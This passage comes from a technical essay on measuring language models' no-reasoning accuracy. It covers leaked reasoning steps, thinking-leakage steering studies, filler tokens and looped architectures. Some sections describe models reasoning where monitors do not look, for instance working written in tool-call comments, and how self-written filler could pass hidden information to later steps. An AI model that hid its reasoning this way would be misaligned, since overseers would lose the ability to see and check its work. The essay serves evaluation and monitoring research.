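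The assumption that the counts are accurate matters more. If only half of all leaks appear in the record, the bound doubles. If the record always shows zero, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on Groq, no number of samples gives a bound. Before relying on the zeros, an evaluator should confirm that the same model, interface and account produce a nonzero count when the model is prompted to reason.

### The one-token test on Gemini 3 Pro

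Capping output at one token should leave no room for hidden reasoning, so it could make the token count unnecessary. A commenter on Greenblatt's filler-token post tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, giving the model a sentence such as "Alice loves cats" and prefilling the reply with "The user says that Alice loves". The next token was always "cats". Prefills never worked on GPT-5, GPT-4 or Grok 4.

The commenter couldn't tell whether Gemini had continued the prefill without reasoning every time, or whether the API had ignored the cap and let the model reason before continuing the prefilled sentence. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because finishing the sentence takes no reasoning, so the result would be "cats" either way.

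Harder questions would show whether Gemini answers immediately or reasons outside the one-token cap. The evaluator could keep the prefill and the cap but use long arithmetic problems with one-digit answers, which Gemini solves reliably with reasoning but only sometimes without it. If Gemini answers immediately, accuracy should stay at its no-reasoning level and response time should barely change with difficulty. If it reasons outside the cap, accuracy should rise to the level it reaches with reasoning, harder problems should take seconds longer, and the total token count should exceed the prompt and answer tokens combined.

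Running the same problems without the prefill would help show whether the cap covers hidden reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro usually reasons on hard problems, so if the cap covers reasoning, most replies should be empty. If correct digits come back after a long delay, the cap doesn't limit hidden reasoning, and a one-token reply on that interface is not evidence of a direct answer.

### Scoring runs that leaked

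Once an evaluator finds leaks, the effect on the score depends on which problems they affect. If a share *q* of runs leak at random and the scorer accepts them all, the expected score is

(1 − *q*) × direct accuracy + *q* × accuracy with reasoning.

In the earlier example of Claude Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's competition problems, a random 10% leak raised the score from 45.2% to 49.7%. For random leaks, dropping the leaked runs is better because it would return the score to 45.2% on average, while marking them wrong would lower it to 40.7%.

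Leaks usually aren't random. If a test has 60 easy problems, which a model answers directly with 70% accuracy, and 40 hard ones, which it answers directly with 10% accuracy, the model would get 42 easy and 4 hard problems right, for a true direct score of 46%. If it instead reasons on half of the hard problems, it gets 42 easy and 2 hard ones right on the 80 problems where it complies.

| How the scorer treats the 20 leaked runs | Right answers | Runs counted | Score |
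|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 44 | 80 | 55% |
| Marks them wrong | 44 | 100 | 44% |

Dropping the leaked runs raises the score by 9 points because it removes only hard problems. Marking those runs wrong instead lowers it by just 2 points, because the model would have failed most of those problems anyway.

Evaluators should report the leak rate and two scores, one that marks leaked runs wrong and one that excludes them. The first score can't be too high if the evaluator has found every leak. The true score lies between the two if the leaked problems are harder than the rest, but it could be higher than both if leaks mostly affect easy problems.

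An evaluator who knows which problems are hard can make a better estimate. In the example, the 20 hard runs that complied were 10% accurate. Applying that rate to all 40 hard problems gives 4 correct answers, and adding the 42 correct answers on easy problems gives the true accuracy of 46%. This works only if the leaked problems are no harder than the other hard ones and every group has enough compliant runs to measure its accuracy.

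Reporting both scores is especially important when comparing settings. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score dropped when Greenblatt added filler, and reporting both scores would help show whether the drop came from more leaks or worse direct answers.

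## Searching outputs and activations for leaked steps

An evaluator has to find the runs with leaked steps before deciding how to score them. Provider records help detect hidden reasoning, but a model can also write steps in text the evaluator already has, such as the reply or the comments in a program. Searching that text takes little effort and doesn't depend on the provider's records. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can also examine the activations.

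### Auditing the text

An audit should cover everything the model generated before its answer, including text before a tool call, the inputs to the call and any special markers that software normally strips out. If a script retries after a malformed reply and leaves the failed attempt in the conversation, the audit should cover that attempt too, because the model can read any steps in it.

When every answer is a number, the number-only rule described earlier catches most leaked steps if the evaluator applies it to the whole raw output. It also rejects replies such as "The answer is 265", which break the no-reasoning condition but contain no working. Further checks can separate harmless openings like this from real steps, and they matter more when a task allows longer output.

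| Check | What it can wrongly flag as a step | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything before the answer | A restatement of the problem | Rare leaks, if the evaluator reads only a sample |
| Searching for equations | An answer such as "x = 3" | Steps written in words |
| Searching for reasoning markers such as "wait" | Ordinary uses of the same words | A plain worked solution |
| Comparing reply lengths | An explanation after the answer | A single short step |
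| Reading tool calls | A comment that only labels a line of code | Working that the log didn't keep |

A search for leaked steps should look for numbers as well as operators, since "322, so 265" contains a step but no equation. If a computer generated the problem, the evaluator can calculate every intermediate value and search for those values. In Greenblatt's sample arithmetic problem, they are −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 133. A small value like 27 may appear by chance, and the search may miss a step if the model takes another route. On the pens problem, for example, it could write "280 + 42 - 57", which doesn't contain 322.

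Reasoning markers are words that models often write when they check their work or change direction, and they differ between models. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, compiled one list from the thinking text of Qwen3 models, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and another from MiniCPM4.1-8B, a small open-weight model, including "moreover", "suppose" and "hence". Per thousand words of thinking, MiniCPM used about 5 words from the Qwen list and 19 from its own. Searching its text with only the Qwen list would find about a fifth of the markers. Combining the lists fixes this but adds words such as "since", "note" and "no", which are also common in textbook solutions.

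A likelihood test avoids word lists altogether. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had a model read a finished reply twice, once after a prompt that turns thinking on and once after a prompt that turns it off. For a reply of *n* tokens, the score is

(1/*n*) × Σ [log P(token | thinking prompt) − log P(token | no-thinking prompt)].

A positive score means the text is more typical of the model's thinking. A token with a probability of 0.2 after the thinking prompt and 0.1 after the other prompt adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. Zhu and colleagues then measured how often a reply from a newly trained model outscored one from the original model in no-thinking mode. If training had changed nothing, this would happen half the time.

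Training the smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, raised the number of reflection words per reply only from 1.2 to 3.3, compared with more than a hundred in its thinking mode. But the likelihood test scored the new replies higher than the originals in 84% of comparisons, revealing a shift that looked minor in the word count. The test can't show that the original replies were free of steps, because they define its 50% baseline. They averaged about 2,500 tokens, which is long enough to contain steps.

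It is better to compare each reply's length with that of a bare answer, and read the longest replies first, than to rely on the average length. If 5% of replies contain an extra 20 tokens of working, the average rises by only one token.

For long replies, length can be a misleading measure of leaked reasoning because it can fall while reasoning markers become denser. After Liu and Honavar gave MiniCPM extra training, its average no-thinking reply shrank from 10,268 tokens to 8,812, while the density of reasoning markers nearly doubled. Before the training, about 32% of its replies got stuck repeating themselves, which adds length without adding reasoning.

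The chat template's markers need a separate search, which should cover both the opening and closing markers of a thinking block. Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the amount by which it had changed Qwen3-8B's weights. At three times the original change, 51% of no-thinking replies contained the closing marker, although the template had already closed the thinking block, and none contained the opening marker. The stray marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it appears when thinking is on.

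### Working written in tool calls

Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reported that turning off Claude Opus 4.5's thinking hardly lowered its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch maintains. The model had access to a Python tool and used it to reason, repeatedly writing long comments in programs that printed something simple.

This works because the conversation keeps each tool call. After the interpreter returns its trivial output, the model gets another turn with its earlier comments in context, so it can continue the argument for as many rounds as the evaluator allows. The thinking setting doesn't affect this text. If the model finally replies with a bare number, a scorer that checks only the last message will treat it as a direct answer.

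Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a score of 5% for the model on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. It doesn't give the thinking setting, so the figure can't be used for either side of Burnham's comparison, and a score that low couldn't fall much anyway. The comments are better evidence because they show where the model did its reasoning.

An evaluator who supplies tools should save the full input to every call as well as the program's output. Any call before the answer breaks the no-reasoning condition, unless it is a forced call whose only input is the answer, but the saved code shows whether the model used Python to calculate or to write notes.

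Leaving out the tools would prevent this workaround, but many FrontierMath problems need computation, so removing Python would change what the test measures.

### Reasoning in the replies of hybrid models

A hybrid reasoning model uses the same weights for a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode, and the prompt selects between them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, checked how different the modes are. They counted reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" across all replies from Qwen3-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

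| Model and mode | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |

Turning thinking off cut reflection words on MATH500 by more than 99% and response length by about 78%. The older model, which Wang and colleagues treat as a pure no-thinking baseline, used no reflection words but still wrote 703 tokens per problem, which is a full worked solution. A count of zero reflection words can therefore be a false negative on every reply.

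They also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the replies of three Qwen3 models. It found reasoning in 92–100% of the no-thinking replies, depending on the model and test. On AIME, it found reasoning in 98% of Qwen3-8B's no-thinking replies, although those replies contained only 24 reflection words in total. Such a judge can detect steps that a word search misses, but it may overlook a single subtraction, so an evaluator should first test it on replies with and without planted steps.

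Wang and colleagues' sample prompt begins by telling the model to reason step by step, even in no-thinking mode, so these results don't mean that the models disobeyed an instruction to answer directly. In that example, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty, wrote numbered steps, stopped to say that something was wrong, and answered 51 to a geometry problem. With thinking on, it correctly answered 113.

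Training affects how much reasoning ends up in the reply. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 base model only on ordinary solutions and another on a mixture of ordinary solutions and long reasoning. In no-thinking mode, the second copy solved 77.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 53.1% for the first, but it wrote 2,971 tokens per problem instead of 430 and used 64,622 reflection words instead of none. On AIME, it averaged only 854 tokens and used one reflection word. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with DeepSeek's models, which resumed thinking most often on AIME. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the leak rate on one set of problems will hold on another.

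A training recipe that combined several improvements cut the average no-thinking reply on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the count of "wait" and similar words from 5,917 to 522. But 585 tokens is still enough for a worked solution. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the no-thinking mode of released hybrid models as "a softened form of thinking". The paper uses "direct answer" to mean a concise reply, which is a much looser standard than an answer with no steps before it.

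### The Thinking Leakage study

Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further in no-thinking mode and report that its accuracy improves. Liu and Honavar asked how much of that improvement comes from the model falling back on its thinking behavior. They call this fallback "thinking leakage". The term is narrower than leakage in general because it concerns the source of a training gain rather than whether a reply contains steps.

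They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, and trained each in no-thinking mode with three methods:

- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a problem and reinforces the ones that do better than the rest.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates reasoning text from an outside dataset.
- Self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher.

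The test had 120 competition problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February and November 2025 rounds of the Harvard–MIT tournament. The models answered every problem 16 times. Scores are averages over all the replies.

To measure the difference between the modes, Liu and Honavar recorded the activations at layer 20 of each original model and averaged them over the tokens it generated. The leakage direction is the difference between two such averages:

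*v* = mean thinking activation − mean no-thinking activation.

Drift is how far the model's no-thinking average has moved along *v* after training, divided by the length of *v*. It is 0 for the original no-thinking mode and 1 for the original thinking mode.

Suppose a toy model has two activations. If the no-thinking average is (2, 1) and the thinking average is (6, 4), then *v* is their difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. If training moves the no-thinking average to (4, 1), the shift is (2, 0), and its component along *v* is (2 × 4 + 0 × 3)/5 = 1.6. Dividing by the length of *v* gives a drift of 1.6/5 = 0.32.

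In Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, 500 steps of GRPO shifted the average no-thinking activation by 66% of the original gap between the modes, and the average thinking activation by only 10%. The two modes became more alike, mainly because the no-thinking activations moved toward the thinking ones.

The text changed along with the activations. Liu and Honavar define marker density as the number of reasoning markers per generated token. Across checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), no-thinking accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with marker density and 0.92 with how closely the shift in activations followed the direction of *v*.

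Liu and Honavar tested whether the activations reflected models learning to write better solutions rather than deliberating more. They built a reference direction from the clean solution a model writes after it has finished thinking. Models that had learned to write better solutions without more deliberation should have moved in this direction. On average, the models tested didn't, and the correlation between accuracy and alignment with the reference direction was only 0.25.

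### Adding the thinking direction

Correlations can't show that drift causes the gain in accuracy, so Liu and Honavar changed the activations directly. This is called steering. While an untrained model generated a no-thinking reply, they added a multiple of *v* to its activations at every token:

*h* → *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the activation at layer 20 and *α* sets the strength. A value of 1 adds the full average difference between the modes. They tried five strengths from 0.5 to 2.

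| Model | Original, no thinking | Best trained checkpoint | Best steered result, no training | Original, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 47.2% | 45.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0% | 44.5% | 42.2% | 54.4% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 18.0% | 43.6% | 46.1% | 58.4% |

Steering recovered between 92% and 110% of the best checkpoint's gain. For Qwen3-8B, steering added 27.3 points, compared with 29.4 from training. Steering with the reference direction at strength 1 left accuracy slightly below the original in all three models and roughly halved the length of their replies.

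The leakage direction alone can produce a gain as large as training did, but the 92–110% figure doesn't mean that nearly all of the training gain came from that direction. The figure comes from the best of five strengths, chosen on the same problems that supplied the score. It also required a much stronger push than GRPO had produced, with a strength of 2 giving the best result for Qwen3-8B. When Liu and Honavar estimated the effect of a push equal to the checkpoint's own drift, the gain was 9.5 points, about a third of the total.

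At the best strength, steering also increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies from 4,268 tokens to 14,587, compared with 17,782 with thinking on. Much of the added accuracy therefore probably came from extra written reasoning rather than better computation within each forward pass.

### Taking it away again

Counter-steering is the reverse test. Liu and Honavar took a trained checkpoint and subtracted the drift it had acquired:

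*h* → *h* − drift × *v*.

If the gain from training depends on the drift toward thinking, counter-steering should lower accuracy. The method was applied to fifteen checkpoints, nine of which had clearly improved while moving toward thinking. Across those nine, it removed 54.5% of the accuracy gain on average and 63.8% of the gain in marker density.

The share of the accuracy gain that disappears is the leakage ratio:

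leakage ratio = (trained accuracy − counter-steered accuracy) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy).

For the best GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, this is (47.2 − 34.9)/(47.2 − 17.8), or about 42%. The ratio ranged from 42% to 79% over the nine checkpoints. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with each training method:

| Training method | After training | After counter-steering | Points lost | Leakage ratio |
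|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 34.9% | 12.3 | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.7% | 26.7% | 15.0 | 63% |
| Self-distillation | 33.1% | 21.0% | 12.1 | 79% |

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean more leakage. Self-distillation has the highest ratio in the table but lost the fewest points. Its total gain was about half of GRPO's, so a similar loss makes up a larger share of it.

Subtracting anything from a model's activations might damage it, which could explain some of the accuracy loss. Liu and Honavar checked this by subtracting the part of the drift that lay along the reference direction or a random one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.2% to 45.9% for the reference direction and 45.5% for the random one. But this is a weak control for the Qwen models because their drift had almost no component in those directions, so subtracting it did very little. The MiniCPM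 result is more convincing because the model's drift along the reference direction was about half as large as its drift along *v*. Removing the drift along the reference direction raised accuracy slightly, from 43.6% to 45.1%, whereas removing the drift along *v* lowered it to 30.4%.

Two other checkpoints had got worse and drifted away from thinking, so the same operation pushed them back toward it. Each improved by only 1.7 points, but general damage from the operation would have made them worse.

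Counter-steering caused more replies to get stuck in loops, especially at the self-distillation checkpoint in the table, where the share rose from 4.8% to 28.2%. Across the checkpoints, 91% of the accuracy loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only replies that ended normally. Loops therefore can't explain the overall result, but they may have inflated the 79% figure.

The gain that remains after counter-steering may also include leakage. The counter-steered GRPO checkpoint still wrote 6,991 tokens per reply, compared with 4,268 for the original model, and its replies had about twice the density of reasoning markers. Liu and Honavar accept that one direction may not capture every form of thinking leakage, and they don't claim that the remaining gain is new ability.

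### Results from a second team

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in no-thinking mode and tested them on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while its average reply grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and its reflection words increased from 1.3 per reply to 13. The likelihood test scored the trained model's replies as more typical of thinking in 94% of comparisons.

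Zhu and colleagues compared activations while the models read identical text after the two prompts. Liu and Honavar had averaged over different texts in the two modes. Thinking text contains more hesitation and checking, so some of the difference they measured came from the words themselves. On Zhu and colleagues' measure, training had still moved Qwen3-8B 56% of the way along the direction from no thinking to thinking.

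To test for cause, they took the small, eight-dimensional part of the trained model's activations that separates the two modes and replaced it with the values from the original model as it read the same tokens. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain in Qwen3-8B. Liu and Honavar's figure for GRPO on the same model is much lower, at 42%, but they removed movement in only one direction and used a different training setup, so the two figures estimate different quantities.

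Both teams' results also suggest that thinking mode sets an upper limit on accuracy. When Liu and Honavar steered the best GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B toward thinking, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 55.3%, just below the original model's 55.7% with thinking on. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change in weights from training and reached 72%, compared with 74% on their problems with thinking on. If training had taught the model a new way to solve problems, there would be no obvious reason for both methods to stop so close to the accuracy of the original thinking mode.

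Zhu and colleagues found a small set of attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens, that attend to the empty thinking block in the prompt and keep the model in no-thinking mode. The shift caused by training passed through the same heads. The empty block is a learned cue, and further training can weaken its effect even when the template stays the same.

### Limits for a direct-answer test

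Neither team's accuracy figures are direct-answer scores. Even before the extra training, the models in Liu and Honavar's study averaged between 4,069 and 10,268 tokens per no-thinking reply. The scorer took the last boxed answer, so a model could work through a problem, reject its first result and still be marked correct. The "no thinking" label referred only to the template used, and replies could still contain reasoning.

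The leakage ratio therefore can't serve as a leak rate or compliance rate. A ratio of 42% means that 42% of a gain in accuracy disappeared when the drift was removed, not that 42% of replies contained steps. Nearly all replies probably did, both before and after training. The corrections for leaked runs described earlier need the number of runs that broke the condition, which has to come from the text or the provider's records.

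The method also requires reading and changing activations during generation. Someone with the weights of Qwen3-8B can do this, but a customer using Claude or GPT-6 Astra through an API can't. Anthropic or OpenAI could run such a test on their own models, though the evidence so far is limited to competition math and to models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

This method would also be hard to apply to a bare answer, because both teams averaged activations over replies of thousands of tokens, whereas "265" may be a single token. An evaluator would have to build a new baseline from short answers. Even then, a large shift in activations toward thinking would not show that the model had broken the no-reasoning condition, because the condition allows any amount of internal computation. With an open-weight model, evaluators can already check the raw output for written steps.

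Activation measurements are more useful for comparing versions of a model. Qwen3-8B's score in no-thinking mode rose from 17.8% to 47.2% after GRPO, with the same template and problems. The activation drift shows that the mode had changed, so the two scores alone don't establish that the model had become far better at solving problems without reasoning. To find out whether direct-answer ability had improved, the evaluator would need to run both versions again and accept only a number as the response.

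## Filler text, repeated problems and models that loop

An answer that is only a number can pass every audit, but the amount of computation used to produce it still depends on the prompt and the model's design. Text after the problem gives the network more token positions at which to compute before it answers. A looped model does more sequential computation at each position. The no-reasoning condition allows both, and both can change the score.

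### Extra positions and extra depth

A model runs its layers at every token of the prompt, even uninformative ones, and attention lets each position use what the model computed at earlier positions. Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 100, therefore give the model extra positions at which to work on a problem, but only if they come after it, because a position can't draw on later text. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised accuracy on open-weight models when it followed the question, but not when it came first.

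Filler adds width (computation that can happen in parallel) but almost no depth (operations that can happen in sequence). Some problems can be solved with more width and less depth. To find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, you can divide 84 by 36, which leaves 12, and then divide 36 by 12, which leaves 0, so the answer is 12. The second division needs the remainder from the first. You can also test every number from 1 to 36 at once and keep the largest that divides both, which takes far more work but fewer sequential steps. Methods like this may explain why, as Greenblatt notes, filler can help with very serial problems even though it can't remove the limit set by the number of layers.

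Repeating the problem also adds positions, and it lets the model process every word of the second copy with the whole problem already in context. In the first copy, the model processes the opening words before it reaches the question at the end.

### From no effect to a clear one

According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with periods in 2023 and saw no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small models can learn to use filler, but only after special training on a narrow task whose written steps can run in parallel. When the training data mixed filler with steps adapted to each problem, models given filler did no better than baseline on the longer inputs.

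Greenblatt's tests of older models are consistent with the null results. Filler changed GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on the competition problems by at most 0.3 points. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt repeated each problem.

The gains were much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On generated arithmetic, it scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, so well over half of the improvement came from the second copy. Forty copies did no better than ten. Filler text produced a similar pattern, with scores of 58.7% after a count to 100 and 55.5% after a count to 1,000. On the competition problems, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with a count to 300 and to 51.2% with five copies.

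Greenblatt then ran a smaller comparison on more models, using the amounts that had worked best for Anthropic's models. This table shows the percentage-point change from the plain prompt.

| Model | Arithmetic, count to 100 | Arithmetic, ten copies | Competition, count to 300 | Competition, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.9 | +13.0 | +5.8 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.6 | +17.1 | +6.7 | +7.5 |
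| Gemini 3 Pro | −21.4 | +15.1 | +7.2 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | −1.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Repeating the problem helps more reliably than adding filler text. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repeats and almost nothing from filler. An evaluator who tried only filler would have concluded that extra positions don't help the model with arithmetic.

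Weaker models gained least in Greenblatt's tests. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions, where extra tokens raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points and helped small open models most. I don't expect one rule to cover both results, because picking a letter differs from producing a number, and added text might change which letter a weak model tends to pick. Long runs of padding tokens also badly hurt three of the four models.

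### Whether the model really computes over the filler

Announcing filler doesn't explain the gain, since Opus 4.5 scored only 45.8% in the control described earlier, where Greenblatt told the model to expect filler but supplied none. The content of the filler hardly matters for this model, which scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

Leaked steps are harder to rule out, because Greenblatt doesn't report compliance rates with and without filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports nearly the same result for Opus 4.5 on similar arithmetic, a rise from 45.8% to 57.0%. But that study used a similar prompt and prefill, so leaked steps could have affected both results.

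Better evidence comes from Brauer and colleagues, who could inspect the activations of the models they tested. DeepSeek V3 solved 31.1% of small systems of equations without filler and 61.0% with it. On a task that required recalling and adding two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers translated the activations at each filler position into the model's top-ranked number there. The first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still present, but the sum was missing.

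They also tested whether the model used these values. For 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, they replaced the stored values that later positions read from the filler with those from the other problem. On average, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The text was unchanged, so the effect must have come from information held at the filler positions.

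The same explanation may not hold for every model. Baherwani and colleagues tested the open-weight Qwen3-235B on multiplication without worked examples and stopped the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text. Filler still raised the score, even though those positions could no longer work on the problem. They suggest that the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or the answer's position in the text. A higher score with filler is therefore good evidence that the extra tokens matter, but only weak evidence that the model used them to work through hidden steps.

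### GPT-6 Astra with filler

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added a count to the end of the user's message and kept the recall prompt and low effort setting from its main test. Astra's score on the competition problems changed as follows.

| Count up to | Change from 77.1% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 points | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | +6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | +9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
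| 500 | +12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

With the count to 500 as filler, Astra answered about 89.5% of the problems correctly, still with no recorded reasoning tokens. The filler more than halved its errors.

The evaluators don't report an announced-filler control for Astra. One would be useful because they also added a sentence about the filler to the system prompt, and that sentence might weaken the recall prompt's instruction not to plan or verify. The run with a count to 10 is a partial control because it included a filler sentence but few extra tokens, and it gained only 2.1 points. The remaining 10 points or so appeared as the count grew longer, which is hard to attribute to wording.

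Filler can lower scores on some tasks. On 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, Astra's score fell by 14.2 points when the filler was a count to 10, but the drop with a count to 500 was small enough to be noise. An evaluator who adds filler to a whole set of tests should also report each test's score without it.

### The fall of Gemini 3 Pro

Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, which is even more surprising given that ten copies of the same problems raised it to 68.3%. The model can evidently use extra positions on arithmetic, and its gain on the competition problems shows that it can handle counting filler, so some interaction between arithmetic and the counting filler must have caused the drop.

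Rule-breaking, which Greenblatt's scoring counts as a wrong answer, is still the most likely cause. If filler helped the compliant replies about as much as it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly two-thirds of them would have been right. The overall score of 31.8% would then mean that only about half of the replies complied.

Baherwani and colleagues found a similar collapse in another model. In their own run with ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy. After filler made of animal names, fruits or colours, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points. Filler can therefore change the kind of reply a model writes, which a strict scorer will record as an arithmetic failure.

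They also found that counting to 100 raised the smaller Gemini 3 Flash's arithmetic score from 51.0% to 61.7%. This is evidence against the idea that numerical filler confuses Gemini 3 models in general. However, Google doesn't guarantee that any setting turns off Flash's thinking, so an evaluator would need to check the token counts for this result too.

An audit of Gemini 3 Pro should start with the raw replies from both runs, matched problem by problem. It should count how many contained reasoning, how many were empty or malformed and how many gave only a wrong number. If most of the lost answers contain reasoning, the 31.8% measures compliance more than arithmetic. If they are only wrong numbers, the filler hurt the calculation, and the auditor should look for answers such as 101, which would mean the model had kept counting. Running the same problems with dots would show whether the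 numbers in the filler caused the drop.

The audit should also check the replies that the scorer accepted. If filler makes the model reason more often and a relay such as OpenRouter drops some of that reasoning, a few of the correct answers may have come from reasoning that doesn't appear in the reply. The 31.8% could then overstate direct-answer accuracy, even though it looks suspiciously low.

### Filler that the model writes itself

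Filler that the model writes can carry information, unlike filler that the evaluator supplies. A model that can choose to write 24, 25 or 26 dots can pass about 1.6 bits to later forward passes. Such a run breaks the no-reasoning condition even though a reader would see only dots.

An evaluator could require an exact filler string and reject every other reply. This would keep reasoning out of the accepted filler, but the rejections might distort the score. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, to write its own filler, and it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 45.8% with counting and 39.2% with dots, compared with 28.7% without filler.

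If the 71% applies to both kinds of filler and Kimi would have failed every problem in the discarded attempts, its overall accuracy would be 32.5% with counting, still above the plain score, and 27.8% with dots, slightly below it. The counting result therefore holds even in this worst case, but the result with dots depends on how the model would have scored in the missing runs.

Selection may also explain the largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but it doesn't accept prefills, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced its results. The error margins suggest how serious this could be. For most models, the margins match one standard error on 1,000 problems. Opus 4.6's margin with filler is 3.1 points, which would correspond to

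0.917 × 0.083 / 0.031² ≈ 79 problems.

The same calculation gives about 410 problems for its score without filler. If the 79 were mostly easy, most of the 30-point gain could disappear on the full set. On multiplication, where the margins are consistent with the full 1,000 problems, Opus 4.6 gained a more typical 7.1 points.

### How a looped model adds depth

A looped model runs each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers. After the last layer, the model sends its internal state back to the first and runs through all 22 again, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of processing. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would, but it doesn't require memory for another set of weights.

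A second pass through the same layers could matter for a direct answer because it allows more operations in a row. If each arithmetic operation took eight layers and had to finish before the next one started, one pass through 22 layers would allow two operations in a row. Two passes would allow five, just enough for Greenblatt's sample arithmetic problem. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but filler alone can't extend the number of operations they can do in sequence.

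The number of loops can vary. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and some designs vary the number by token. Raschka describes another model that lets the person running it choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. Its accuracy on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, but its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems kept improving. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce different math scores, and a reader couldn't tell from the text how many loops were used.

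### What OpenAI has said about Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*.

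Pachocki's statement gives a limit on Astra's depth but doesn't reveal its design. Raschka points out that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers and no loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra has three or four loops, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. The training section of OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of layers or loops.

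The limit is also looser than it sounds. If it also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol could have half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra twice the depth of GPT-4, making Astra four times as deep as its predecessor, Sol. Astra and Sol could also have the same depth.

### Whether looping explains the direct answers

Subramani found that Astra is far better than Sol at questions that take several steps when neither model writes anything down. In the time-horizon test, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups with perfect accuracy. Looping is a plausible explanation because it provides the sequential computation these tasks need. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment in which reusing layers improved performance on multi-step math but hardly changed how much information a model could store.

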